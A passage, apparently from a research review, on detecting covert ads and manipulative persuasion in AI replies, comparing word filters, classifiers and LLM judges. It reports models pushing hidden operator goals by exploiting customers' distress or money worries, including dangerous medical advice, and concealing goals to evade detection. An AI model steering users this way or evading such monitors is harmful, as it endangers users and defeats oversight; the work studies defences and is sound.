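The token classifier was less accurate at marking exactly where an ad was, and often recognised that an answer contained an ad without marking its parts correctly. The study counted an item, advertiser or other stretch of advertising text as correct only if every tag was right. ModernBERT marked 81.8% of these correctly in the original ads, but 69.4% in covert rational ads by the newer models. An ad blocker needs the exact position to avoid deleting useful text, and Touché's 2026 task asked entrants to mark and remove ads as well as detect them.

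The classifier may also have relied on traces of the insertion. A model had added every ad to a finished answer, so the ads may not have fitted the surrounding text perfectly. Heineking and colleagues plan to test answers in which the advertiser's interest influences the wording from the start. Such answers might have no separate passage for a token classifier to tag.

Many of the hints and guilt appeals in earlier examples, such as "Your surgeon has done this hundreds of times" and "You're leaving already?", don't name anything for sale. Neither does a sales assistant's appeal to a worry the customer has disclosed. A developer could train a token classifier to tag such sentences, but people would first have to agree on which words steer the user.

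Researchers could test how much the token classifier relies on brand names by replacing every brand name in the test set, in both ads and ordinary answers, with a general word such as "lantern". If the classifier still caught nearly all the covert ads, it would have to be using something other than the name, and would be more likely to catch hints as well.

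## Sales assistants with a goal the customer cannot see

A sales assistant on a company's own website, unlike an inserted ad, may not need to name a product, because the customer is already asking about one. The assistant can sway the customer's decision by using a worry the customer has mentioned. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used one dataset to test lexical filters, trained classifiers and LLM judges on this kind of steering.

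Adding an assistant to a website takes little more than a plugin. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer et al., 2025) found 10,417 websites that used one of 17 chatbot plugins, which connect a site to a commercial language model. The site's operator writes a system prompt, instructions that the model reads before the conversation and the customer never sees, and can include a sales goal in it.

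### Two options and a hidden goal

Jiang and colleagues used 540 invented scenarios from 12 areas of everyday life. In each, a customer chooses between two options, such as buying a used car with or without an independent inspection. The researchers first recorded what each of 15 language models recommended when it had no goal. They then made the other option the operator's goal, so that if the model now argued for it, the instruction was the likely reason. This design leaves out goals that agree with the model's own advice.

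The models wrote 619,600 replies in total, across several versions of the instruction. The customer never saw the instruction in any version, so "overt" means only that the model was not told to hide the goal. The last column pools the results for the nine open-source models.

| Version | What the system prompt adds | Replies that push the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No goal | Nothing | 13.9% |
| Overt | Get the customer to choose this option | 54.1% |
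| Policy | The same, with approval from management and the legal team | 62.5% |
| Incentive | The same, with 100 points if the customer agrees and none otherwise | 69.3% |
| Covert | The same as overt, but hide the goal and sound like a neutral adviser | 26.2% |

Each customer message also included one sentence about the customer's situation, in either a vulnerable or a control version, while the rest of the message stayed the same. A reply is an exploitative push if it uses that sentence to argue for the operator's option. An assistant can exploit a control sentence too, for instance by telling a customer with plenty of money that the price hardly matters, so the researchers measured how much more often assistants exploited the vulnerable version than the control. The table gives this difference in percentage points under the overt goal.

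| Vulnerable version | Control version | Open-source models | Closed-source models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious and unable to think straight | Calm and in no hurry | +6.7 | +8.7 |
| Very short of money | No money worries | +10.4 | +9.0 |
| Doesn't understand how these things work | Knows in some detail | −3.4 | −6.8 |
| Has nobody to talk to about it | Has family and friends | 0.0 | −0.6 |

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the operator's goal, and 12 used the customer's distress or money worries to support it. The kind of goal affected which of these they used. When the goal was a more expensive or faster option, distress raised exploitation by 14.5 points in the open-source models. When the goal was to skip some protection, such as an inspection, money worries raised it by 12.7 points.

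Gemini-3-Flash pushed the overt goal in 91.4% of its replies, GPT-5.4-mini in 31.3% and GPT-6.1-sol in 2.1%. GPT-5.4-mini's replies, however, exploited money worries less often than their controls did. In one case, it was instructed to sell a $120 seat selection but advised a customer who was short of money not to buy it.

### A head injury and a reason to stay at home

In one of the study's examples, a customer has hit their head hard, feels unwell and is very anxious. Gemini-3.6-Flash has the overt goal of getting the customer to sleep it off at home instead of going to the emergency room. Under the study's design, this means that the model recommended the emergency room when it had no goal. Its reply does four things:

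1. It sympathises, acknowledging that "hitting your head hard and feeling unwell is scary".
2. It turns the fear into a reason, with the words "since you're feeling so overwhelmed right now".
3. It presents sleeping it off in a dark room as the best thing the customer can do.
4. It predicts that the customer will probably feel much better after some rest.

Jiang and colleagues call the sentence that uses the disclosure the "lever sentence". In this case, that sentence contains no medical reason for staying at home. If anything, being unable to think straight after a blow to the head is a reason to see a doctor.

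A filter that searches for "since you're" would also flag a good reply, such as "Since you're feeling so overwhelmed, ask someone to drive you to the emergency room." A bad reply could push the same dangerous option as before without exploiting the customer's fear, as in this invented example: "I'm sorry you're feeling overwhelmed. Most bumps on the head heal by themselves, so stay at home tonight." The reply mentions the customer's distress but doesn't use it as an argument, so under the study's definition it is a push without exploitation.

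In the study, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, given a policy goal, talked a calm customer out of a second opinion before spinal surgery by citing the support of "our medical and legal teams". A perfect filter for exploitation would let this reply through, although many people would want to stop it.

The assistants' tactics tended to vary with the customer's vulnerability. When customers were distressed, about 70% of the lever sentences promised emotional relief. When customers were short of money, 72% to 77% presented the cost as a saving or an investment. When customers had nobody to ask, the assistants most often offered them someone to rely on. These percentages are rough, because one model sorted the sentences into tactics and a second agreed with it only moderately well (a kappa, or agreement score, of 0.67 out of 1).

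### What word counts can find

Jiang and colleagues tested the filters on three tasks. The first was to find exploitative pushes among all replies, most of which contain no push. The second was to separate exploitative pushes from other pushes. The third was to tell whether a push came from an operator's goal or the model had favoured that option without one.

Their lexical filters counted words and short runs of words, and weighted each count by TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). In its basic form, the weight is:

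weight = count in this reply × log(number of replies ÷ number of replies that contain the term)

A word that appears in every reply gets a weight of zero, because log 1 = 0. With natural logarithms, a word found in one reply in a hundred gets a weight of about 4.6 each time it occurs. A simple classifier then combines these weighted counts into a score.

| Task | Word counts (AUROC) | Fine-tuned classifiers (AUROC) |
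|---|---|---|
| Find exploitative pushes among all replies | 83–86% | 94–97% |
| Separate exploitative from other pushes | 67–70% | 85–92% |
| Trace a push to its operator | 84–87% | 86–90% |

The 83–86% looks respectable, but a filter could score that well without recognising exploitation at all. Take 1,000 replies from the open-source models, half of them without a goal and half with an overt one. At the rates above, about 340 would push the operator's option. In the study's own mix of such replies, 9.1% were exploitative, which makes 91 of the 340. Now imagine a filter that recognises every push but can't tell one kind from another. It would rank the 91 above all 660 replies that push nothing and tie with the other 249 pushes:

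AUROC = (660 + ½ × 249) ÷ 909 ≈ 86%

Only 27% of the replies it flagged would be exploitative. This calculation doesn't prove that the word counts worked this way, because the study's test for this task may have had a different mix of replies, but it fits the word counts' much lower scores when every reply in the test was a push.

### Classifiers and judges on the harder task

The table shows how well each filter separates exploitative pushes from other pushes, averaged over five model families. The classifiers were trained on the open-source models' replies. The judges are zero-shot, meaning their prompts contained no labelled examples.

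| Filter | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts, reply only | 69.6% | 63.7% |
| Word counts, message and reply | 67.8% | 62.3% |
| RoBERTa classifier, reply only | 86.2% | 78.8% |
| RoBERTa classifier, message and reply | 88.7% | 81.5% |
| DeBERTa classifier, reply only | 86.7% | 79.3% |
| DeBERTa classifier, message and reply | 90.6% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B judge | 53.8% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B judge | 54.4% | 52.8% |
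| Phi-4 judge | 54.7% | 53.2% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash judge | 64.3% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini judge | 66.6% | 61.5% |

The trained classifiers did best by a wide margin. They did slightly better on GPT and Gemini replies, which they weren't trained on, than on replies from open-source models. The judges came last, behind the word counts. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers scored the Gemini and GPT judges only on replies with an overt goal.

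All five judges are small or low-cost models, so a stronger judge might do much better. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, found a different order when they compared filters for sexism in Arabic YouTube comments. F1, averaged over sexist and other comments, was 0.70 for word weights, 0.77 for their best standard classifier, and 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Terra, which had a definition of sexism and 24 labelled examples in its prompt. Sexism in a comment may also be easier to judge than a salesperson's use of a customer's worry.

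For the word counts and the judges on this task, Jiang and colleagues give AUROC and accuracy but not recall. Accuracy narrows down the missing figure. A classifier that read only the customer's message scored exactly 50%, which suggests that the test set was half exploitative and half not. In that case:

accuracy = (recall + 1 − false-positive rate) ÷ 2

recall − false-positive rate = 2 × accuracy − 1

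The gap between recall and the false-positive rate would be 66 points for the best DeBERTa classifier, 27 for word counts on the reply, 23 for the GPT-5.4-mini judge and 4 for the Llama judge. A 23-point gap could mean that the GPT-5.4-mini judge catches 30% of exploitative pushes and wrongly flags 7% of the others, or that it catches 90% and wrongly flags 67%, and a developer would use those two filters very differently.

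In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, a small hackathon project, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) had some assistants steer simulated users towards bad decisions, then asked LLM judges whether each assistant was manipulative. When asked for a yes or no, the judges raised almost no false alarms but missed 73% of the manipulative assistants. When the judges instead gave scores from 0 to 10 and the researchers used a threshold of 2, they missed 20%. Evidently the judges had detected some signs of manipulation, but not enough for a "yes". The models are now old, and judging a whole assistant is a different task from judging a single attempt at persuasion, but the results suggest that a developer should ask a judge for a score rather than a yes or no.

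### Missed cases, and false alarms at a realistic rate

The table gives the study's figures for the share of exploitative pushes missed by the DeBERTa classifier that read both the message and the reply.

| Situation | Open-source, vulnerable | Open-source, control | Closed-source, vulnerable | Closed-source, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | 19.2% | 15.8% | 17.6% | 8.0% |
| Money | 28.6% | 10.4% | 30.4% | 3.3% |
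| Knowledge | 28.5% | 15.7% | 27.6% | 9.5% |
| Someone to ask | 15.0% | 8.1% | 13.7% | 8.8% |

The classifier missed more pushes in every row when the customer was vulnerable. The gap was widest for money, where the classifier missed about three in ten pushes on customers who were short of money. Jiang and colleagues suggest that kind replies to worried customers also mention the worry, so a sentence that comforts the customer and one that uses the worry to push a sale share most of their words. They recommend a lower threshold, or human review, for replies to customers who disclose distress or money worries. A lower threshold would also flag more of the comforting replies.

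These figures come from a test in which every reply was a push. The researchers also report precision and recall for finding exploitative pushes among all replies, using the mix in which 9.1% were exploitative.

| Classifier | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, reply only | 91.2% | 58.2% | 55.2% |
| RoBERTa, message and reply | 94.2% | 67.1% | 65.4% |
| DeBERTa, reply only | 90.8% | 57.9% | 52.8% |
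| DeBERTa, message and reply | 93.3% | 63.0% | 62.7% |

In 1,000 replies, the best of these would catch 61 of the 91 exploitative pushes, miss the other 30 and wrongly flag about 32 other replies. A classifier with an AUROC of 94% can therefore still miss a third of the cases, at a threshold the researchers chose to balance precision and recall. Reading the message raised RoBERTa's AUROC by only 3 points, but its recall by 9 points and its precision by 10.

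The 9.1% rate of exploitative replies may be far too high for real traffic, since half of the conditions in this mix gave the model a goal that went against its own advice. If 1% of replies were exploitative, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 16%. The scenarios were also single exchanges, whereas a real customer might reveal a worry in one message and the assistant might use it to push a sale several messages later.

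### The same reply after a different message

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether classifiers could use the customer's message. Their method resembles the one in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019), in which people edited texts as little as possible to change their labels. Classifiers trained on the original texts failed on the edited ones, which showed that they had relied on cues that merely correlated with the label.

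In the sales study, the researchers took each reply in which an open-source model with an overt goal pushed the customer, and kept it unchanged while replacing the customer's sentence with its opposite. One assistant had urged a waiter who was short of money to stop his antibiotics early and "Save your hard-earned money". If the waiter had written that money was not an issue, the same words would no longer exploit a money worry. Two LLM judges relabelled every pair of message and reply.

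This gave 4,810 pairs, of which 4,226 belonged to replies whose label changed with the message. The table shows the accuracy of DeBERTa classifiers trained on such pairs.

| Pairs | Message only | Reply only | Message and reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 58.0% | 50.5% | 91.7% |
| Label changes | 59.1% | 50.0% | 96.1% |
| Label changes and the swap reads naturally | 48.8% | 50.0% | 93.7% |

A classifier that sees only the reply scores 50% by design, because each of these replies appears once as exploitative and once as non-exploitative, like "The clinic closes at five" in its two settings. The 96.1% is more informative because it shows that a fairly small classifier can learn to connect a message with a reply.

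A filter that adds up word weights couldn't learn this connection even if it read both texts. Suppose that the message adds *a* to the score if money is tight and *b* if it isn't. A reply that urges saving adds *c*, and one that urges a treat adds *d*. The filter flags any score above a threshold *t*. It should flag the reply that fits the customer's situation and pass the other:

*a* + *c* > *t* and *b* + *d* > *t*

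*a* + *d* < *t* and *b* + *c* < *t*

The first line requires *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* to be more than 2*t*, and the second requires it to be less. No weights can satisfy both, so the filter gets at least one of the four cases wrong. This may be why adding the message slightly lowered the word counts' scores on the harder task but raised the classifiers' scores.

However, the judges rated only 14.3% of the swapped pairs as natural, compared with 40.0% of the originals. For example, an assistant that urges a wealthy customer to save every penny seems to ignore what the customer said. A classifier could therefore do well by noticing that the reply doesn't fit the message, without recognising exploitation. The classifier's 93.7% score on the natural swaps is evidence against this explanation, but the judges rated at most about 340 swapped replies as natural.

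The test also can't show how often the message decides the label in practice, because the researchers built it from opposites. In an older study of Wikipedia discussions, *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) found that only about 5% of comments in one experiment got the opposite toxicity label when annotators didn't see the context. They found no evidence that context made toxicity classifiers more accurate. Exploitation probably depends on context more than rudeness does, because it requires something to exploit.

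### How much the reply gives away

Most of the exploitation in the sales study was detectable from the reply alone. In the ordinary test, DeBERTa reached 79.3% accuracy without the customer's message and 83.0% with it. Many replies restate context from the message. The antibiotics reply, for example, begins by acknowledging that money is tight, so a filter can detect the worry without the waiter's message.

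The classifiers relied on more than a few phrases. The most telling phrases were "since you", "given your" and "you mentioned". Jiang and colleagues had Phi-4 paraphrase every reply, once freely and once with these phrases banned. AUROC fell by 1.3 points on the free paraphrases and by 3.2 points, from 86.7% to 83.5%, when the phrases were banned. A word list built on those phrases would presumably have lost far more.

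In another test, the system prompt told assistants not to repeat personal details. The classifiers, which could still read the message, did as well as before. But in neither test was a model trying to get replies past a filter; Phi-4 was only rewording them. A sales assistant trained against the classifier might find wordings that lower its score much further.

The classifiers had more trouble with new vulnerabilities than with new wording. When the researchers trained classifiers on three of the four vulnerabilities and tested them on the fourth, AUROC was 73.0%, compared with 84.0% for classifiers trained on the same number of replies covering all four. This makes sense if assistants use different tactics for different worries. A classifier that has learned to recognise promises of relief may not recognise an offer of companionship. AUROC fell by 6.2 points when customers described a familiar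 worry in unfamiliar words, and hardly changed when the researchers left a whole domain out of training.

The classifiers also need many labelled examples. With only 824 training replies, DeBERTa's AUROC fell to between 60% and 66%, below that of word counts in the main test. A developer with a few hundred labelled replies may therefore gain nothing by replacing a word list with a neural model.

### Tracing a push to the operator

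A regulator may want to know whether a manipulative reply followed the operator's instructions. If an assistant pushes an expensive plan because its operator told it to, the operator is responsible, but if it does so without instruction, the model may be at fault. The classifiers distinguished these cases well when the goal was overt, with an AUROC of 94.9% for open-source replies.

Assistants given the covert instruction had to write "the way a neutral, balanced advisor would". In one example, a customer short of money asks about a $3,000 laser package. Gemini-3.6-Flash offers "an honest breakdown" of the costs but ends by suggesting monthly financing that would lock the customer into the package. Classifiers trained on overt replies were much worse at tracing such pushes but could still detect exploitation.

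| Test replies | Separate exploitative from other pushes | Trace a push to its operator |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source, overt goal | 88.6% | 94.9% |
| Open-source, covert goal | 89.4% | 61.2% |
| Closed-source, overt goal | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| Closed-source, covert goal | 90.1% | 53.3% |

Both people and model judges had trouble detecting covert goals. Two annotators reached 56% and 66% accuracy on 50 covert pushes, where guessing gives 50%. The GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.6-Flash judges did slightly worse than guessing on covert replies, with AUROCs of 44.3% and 46.5%. This may be because an assistant trying to sound neutral leaves fewer signs of selling than one that favours the same option without being told to.

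The classifier trained on overt replies scored 88.3% when models were told to hide the goal by writing like a caring friend, but 48.0% when they were told to hide it by giving only plain facts in a calm tone. Concealment also had a drawback for the operator, because open-source models pushed the goal about half as often when they had to hide it.

Broader training restored much of the classifiers' performance. Jiang and colleagues trained new classifiers on a mix of replies with overt, covert, policy and incentive goals, without increasing the total number of replies. AUROC on covert closed-source replies rose from 53.3% to 84.3%, and fell by less than 2 points on the other kinds. Much of this gain came from the covert examples. Without them, the classifiers reached only 59.5% on covert open-source replies. But training on a mix of overt, caring-friend and plain-facts replies raised this to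 81.7%, so classifiers can learn to recognise one form of concealment partly from others.

An operator could still invent a style that isn't in the training data. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require operators to register their commercial goals, so that an auditor could look up a goal instead of inferring it from the wording. That would work only if operators registered their goals honestly.

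### Judges that knew the goal

The labels in this study also came from LLM judges. Two larger models were given the operator's goal and judged whether each reply promoted it and whether it did so exploitatively. Their labels closely matched those of human annotators, with kappas of 0.88 and 0.89. The judges in the filter comparison were not given the goal, and none averaged more than 62% accuracy on exploitation.

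This contrast suggests that telling a judge the goal helps it a great deal. In the head-injury example, a judge told that the operator wants the customer to stay at home can look for sentences that encourage this and check what they rely on. Without the goal, "rest in a quiet, dark room" may look like ordinary advice. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found a similar pattern on seven other benchmarks. They compared three judges whose prices differed at least tenfold, and the information the judges received mattered more than which judge was used.

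The sales study can't prove that seeing the goal made the labelling judges better, because they were also larger than the weaker judges. A fair test would give one model the same replies and the same question, with and without the goal. The goal also isn't always necessary, since the DeBERTa classifier agreed with the labels 83% of the time without seeing it, after training on thousands of examples. The weaker judges had neither the goal nor any examples, and either might have helped them.

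Telling a judge that an assistant is trying to sell something could also bias it toward reading a harmless expression of sympathy as a tactic. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) showed that a single sentence of background can change verdicts on identical text. When the researchers told judges that low scores would lead to a model's retraining or shutdown, the judges became more lenient, by up to 9.8 percentage points, and never mentioned the sentence in their written reasoning. Gupta and colleagues tested a different kind of background, but the same method would work here. Researchers could give judges a false goal for the assistant and count how many labels changed.

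A labeller's close agreement with people makes a large bias less likely but doesn't rule one out. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found that language models often mistake remarks addressed to "you" for toxic ones. Claude Haiku flagged 12% of harmless news comments that contained no "you" and 51% of those with four or more. Yue and Vance also proved that a labeller can agree with people at a kappa of 0.9 and still misrepresent how toxicity changes over a conversation. The same bias could affect the sales study, whose most telling phrases all contain "you" or "your". If the labelling judges were too quick to flag such phrases, a classifier trained on their labels would learn the same mistake and be marked correct for repeating it. However, Haiku didn't show this bias in conversations between people and chatbots, which are closer to sales chats than news comments are.

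Agreement was also lower on the question that matters most here, whether a reply's push toward the goal was exploitative, than on whether the reply pushed the goal at all (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60 versus 0.85). The 0.60 is only a little higher than the 0.516 for hidden premises in political tweets. Filters tend to make more errors on disputed cases. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's study, the classifiers and GPT-5.6 Terra made errors on 30% to 45% of the comments that divided the annotators, and on 9% to 23% of the others. A test that left out disputed replies would therefore make a filter look more accurate than it would be on real sales chats, where it has to judge every reply.

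## Subtly persuasive texts read by LLM judges

The LLM judges in the sales study had to distinguish between kinds of persuasion. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) asked judges a simpler question, whether a text contains persuasion at all, but made it harder to answer by having language models tone the persuasion down. Their dataset, Persuaficial, contains about 65,000 model-written texts in English, German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian.

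### One passage, four rewrites

The researchers started with human-written passages labeled "persuasive" in existing datasets. The English ones came from news articles, posts on X by diplomats and other officials, and ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people try to change a poster's mind. The passages in other languages all came from news. Four language models each wrote four new versions of every passage. The table gives an invented example of each version.

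| Version | Instruction to the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Wake up! This reckless bypass will destroy our village, and the council doesn't care. |
| Paraphrase | Keep the meaning and the level of persuasion | Open your eyes! The council's foolhardy bypass will ruin our village, and nobody there minds. |
| Subtle | Make the persuasion subtler and harder to detect | The bypass might cost the village much of what residents value, and the council has yet to show that this concerns it. |
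| Stronger | Make the persuasion more effective | Wake up before it's too late! This disastrous bypass will wipe out the village we love, and the heartless council couldn't care less. |
| Free | Write something persuasive from a neutral sentence | Join your neighbours and stop the bypass today! |

For the free version, a model first reduced the passage to a neutral sentence, such as "The council plans to build a bypass," and the writing model received only that sentence.

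The same four models then acted as judges, reading one text at a time and answering yes or no. Their prompt listed six kinds of persuasion: attacks on someone's reputation, justification, oversimplification, distraction, calls to act or think in a certain way, and manipulative wording. Each English test combined 500 persuasive texts with 500 human-written ones labelled non-persuasive. The table shows the results for English news as F1, which balances precision and recall.

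| Judge | Original | Paraphrase | Subtle | Stronger | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Across the three English sources, F1 was on average 20.42% lower for subtle versions than for the originals. It was 5.33% higher for stronger versions and 9.75% higher for free ones. The other five languages showed the same pattern. On French news, for example, GPT-4.1 Mini's F1 was 0.75 for the originals, 0.43 for subtle versions and 0.93 for free ones.

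The drop in F1 on subtle versions must come mostly from the change in tone rather than from signs that a model wrote them. Such signs might have influenced the judges, since all the non-persuasive texts had human authors. But models also wrote the paraphrases, and F1 for those was only 0.67% lower than for the originals.

### Working out what the judges missed

F1 can make a poor judge look adequate. A judge that flagged every text in these tests would have an F1 of 0.667, from 50% precision and 100% recall, which is higher than any judge scored on the subtle news texts.

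The study doesn't report recall, but its design makes it possible to calculate. Each judge read the same 500 non-persuasive texts in every test on English news, so its number of false alarms never changed:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (hits + false alarms + 500)

On free versions of the news passages, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.8969 for three of the four writing models. We would expect identical scores if it flagged all 500 texts each time. It would then have raised 115 false alarms, because 1,000 ÷ 1,115 = 0.8969, and its score of 0.7398 on the originals would correspond to 361 hits. The same method gives almost exact whole numbers of hits for the other judges and versions, which suggests that the assumption is right.

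| Judge | False-positive rate | Recall, original | Recall, subtle | Recall, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 23% | 72% | 31% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 77% | 38% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 81% | 64% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46% | 89% | 71% | 97% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash did better than GPT-4.1 Mini on subtle texts partly because it flagged more texts of every kind. It caught 71% of the subtly persuasive texts but also flagged nearly half of the innocent ones. Still, its recall was about 25 points above its false-positive rate, compared with 8 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and 30 for Gemma. On the human-written originals, the gap was wider for GPT-4.1 Mini (49 points) than for Gemini (42). A developer who chose a judge by its results on human-written propaganda could therefore pick one that barely works on subtle text.

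None of these judges would be precise enough to block text automatically. If 2% of texts were subtly persuasive and the rest were like the innocent news passages, only about 3% of the flags from either GPT-4.1 Mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash would be correct.

The prompt probably caused some of the misses, because it told judges that they were "very conservative" and should answer no unless fully sure. In the hackathon project on malicious assistants, judges missed far fewer cases when they gave scores. Modzelewski and colleagues asked only for yes or no, so their results don't show how well these judges could rank the texts. All four models are also well behind the best models of late 2026.

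By the same calculation, GPT-4.1 Mini flagged about 81% of the persuasive comments in ChangeMyView and 80% of the non-persuasive ones, so its answers were almost useless for predicting the labels. But the dataset was built to study which arguments succeed, and a "non-persuasive" comment there may be a sincere attempt that failed. In Austin's terms, the judge may have recognised the act of arguing while the label recorded its effect. If so, many of these false alarms were reasonable judgments about whether a comment tried to persuade.

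### More "might" and fewer commands

To find out how the rewrites differed from the originals, the researchers measured 196 features of the English texts, such as how often commas or imperatives occur. For each feature, they compared every persuasive original with its rewrite and calculated an effect size, Cohen's *d*:

*d* = average difference ÷ standard deviation of the differences

Suppose the rewrites average one more "might" per 100 words than the originals. If the standard deviation of the differences is 2.2 per 100 words, *d* is about 0.45. A negative *d* means the feature is less common in the rewrites.

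GPT-4.1 Mini's subtle versions used "might" more often (*d* = 0.45) and had a larger share of text in plain declarative sentences (*d* = 0.47). They used "you" and "I" less often (*d* = −0.40 and −0.37). The stronger versions had more comparative and superlative adverbs (*d* ≈ 0.5 for each). Imperatives became more common in the free versions by all four models, with *d* ranging from 0.60 for GPT-4.1 Mini to 1.25 for Gemma.

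These changes would make a word list like the five-pattern filter in the second-opinion example less effective. When a model persuades freely, its text would often trigger the filter's patterns, especially the one for imperatives. Subtle persuasion contains fewer of the words those patterns match, and plain statements contain none. This is an inference from the averages, since the study didn't run a word list on the texts.

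The developer could add "might" to the list, but careful writers use it to express uncertainty. The filter would then flag "These tablets might make you drowsy" and pass "These tablets are perfectly safe." An assistant that rewrote its flagged replies might learn to sound more certain than the evidence allows.

A learned filter could fail for a different reason, by detecting who wrote a text instead of whether it is persuasive. Simple classifiers that used only the 196 features distinguished GPT-4.1 Mini's subtle versions from the human originals with 84% to 87% accuracy. Both groups were persuasive, so the classifiers had learned to tell the model's writing from human writing. That would be useless for filtering a chatbot, because a model writes all of its replies. A developer who trained a classifier on Persuaficial's model-written persuasive texts and human-written innocent ones could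 easily end up with one that detected authorship but appeared to detect persuasion.

### Do the subtle versions still persuade?

The judges may have answered "no" because the rewriting had removed some of the persuasion. This is plausible because the instructions were to make the persuasion subtler while keeping all the original techniques, but one of the six techniques was manipulative wording, which includes loaded and exaggerated language. If a passage's only persuasive technique was calling a bypass "reckless", a neutral rewrite would remove it, and "no" would be the right answer.

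The researchers had two trained annotators check 400 of the English rewrites. A text passed if both agreed that it was faithful to the facts, contained persuasion and followed its instruction. The pass rate was 88.2%, and most failures involved small factual changes. On the two criteria about persuasion alone, 97.69% passed.

That leaves about nine failures in 400. The study doesn't report results for subtle versions separately, but if 100 of the 400 texts were subtle and all nine failures were among them, 91% of the subtle texts would still have passed. GPT-4.1 Mini's recall fell by 41 points between the originals and the subtle versions, so even in that worst case, texts that had lost all their persuasion would explain only a small part of the drop.

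However, the annotators had an easier task than the judges. They compared each text with the instruction behind it, so they knew it was meant to persuade. They also had no innocent texts to mistake for persuasive ones. A fairer comparison would mix subtle and innocent texts and ask people the same question as the judges. If people also missed most of the subtle texts, a judge's "no" would be weaker evidence that it had read the text poorly.

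The annotators also checked only whether a text contained any persuasion, however weak. Their checks support the claim that LLM judges miss persuasion in these texts, but they don't show how much the missed persuasion influences readers. Readers may find the subtle line about the bypass less persuasive than "Wake up!", or they may trust it more because it sounds fair. Comparing readers' opinions after each version would show which is true.

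### Understanding a hint when asked

A judge that couldn't understand hints would have little chance of catching subtle persuasion. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (Koo, Lee et al., 2025) tested this ability with 120 statements, each used in two settings. In one setting, for example, Cheolsu says "It's nice outside" when Younghee asks about the weather. In the other, Younghee says it to suggest going out when Cheolsu keeps lying on the couch at the weekend.

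Twelve language models and 52 young Korean adults chose the speaker's purpose from four options. One wrong option was always the purpose the same words had in the other setting.

| | Direct meaning | Indirect meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 75% | 80% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69% | 75% |
| GPT-4 | 85% | 58% |
| Mistral-medium | 88% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64% | 37% |

GPT-4 and Mistral-medium did better than people when the speaker meant the words literally, and much worse when the speaker didn't. We would expect this from a model that leans towards literal readings. Only Claude 3 Opus resembled the human participants.

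Statements that served as requests or suggestions were the hardest for both people and models. People interpreted 72% of them correctly, Claude 3 Opus 63% and GPT-4 38%. A filter for steering language most needs to catch this kind of indirect directive. But some answers in the answer key are debatable. In one item, a member of staff tells people queuing outside a restaurant, "It's sold out," and the key treats this as a suggestion to eat elsewhere. All 52 people and all 12 models interpreted it as information, so the key may be wrong.

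These results describe models from 2024 and earlier. In 2023, Laura Ruis and colleagues also tested models on short exchanges like Alan and Barb's, where the model must decide whether an indirect reply means yes or no. In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) cite that work among several studies in which models struggled with implied meaning. They then trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, to compare what a speaker said with what the speaker would probably have said if they had meant something else. Its accuracy on Ruis and colleagues' test rose from 82.7% to 86.5%, within a percentage point of estimated human accuracy.

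The best newer models understand most short hints. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) presents a multiple-choice test in English and Chinese that includes indirect requests, irony and jokes. On indirect speech, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 97% in English and 100% in Chinese, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 93% and 98%. On a larger set of short exchanges in which an indirect reply means yes or no, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 86% and 89%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 66% and 77%.

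The test also includes longer dialogues adapted from an American sitcom and a Chinese one. In the table, "broken maxims" are remarks that imply something by seeming to break one of Grice's rules of conversation.

| Task | English speakers | Gemini 3.5 Flash, English | Chinese speakers | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 66% | 78% | 67% | 85% |
| Irony | 85% | 95% | 90% | 95% |
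| Broken maxims | 79% | 87% | 91% | 90% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash did better than the native speakers on five of the six tasks, although only ten people took the test in each language. Most of the other models did worse than people on these dialogues, and a larger share of their wrong answers were literal readings. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the Persuaficial judges, scored 95% on indirect speech in English, but 65% on the yes-or-no replies and 27% to 48% on the longer dialogues.

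Models can also read too much into a remark. In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) put the same question in different situations and asked what the speaker was implying. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

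On the 400 hardest items, OpenAI's o3 scored 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65% and GPT-5 scored 62%, while people averaged 88%. The choice of items probably exaggerates the gap. Arai and Ren kept only those on which at least four of five people agreed, which nearly guarantees a high human average. They then favoured items where people disagreed with the answer GPT-4o had originally written.

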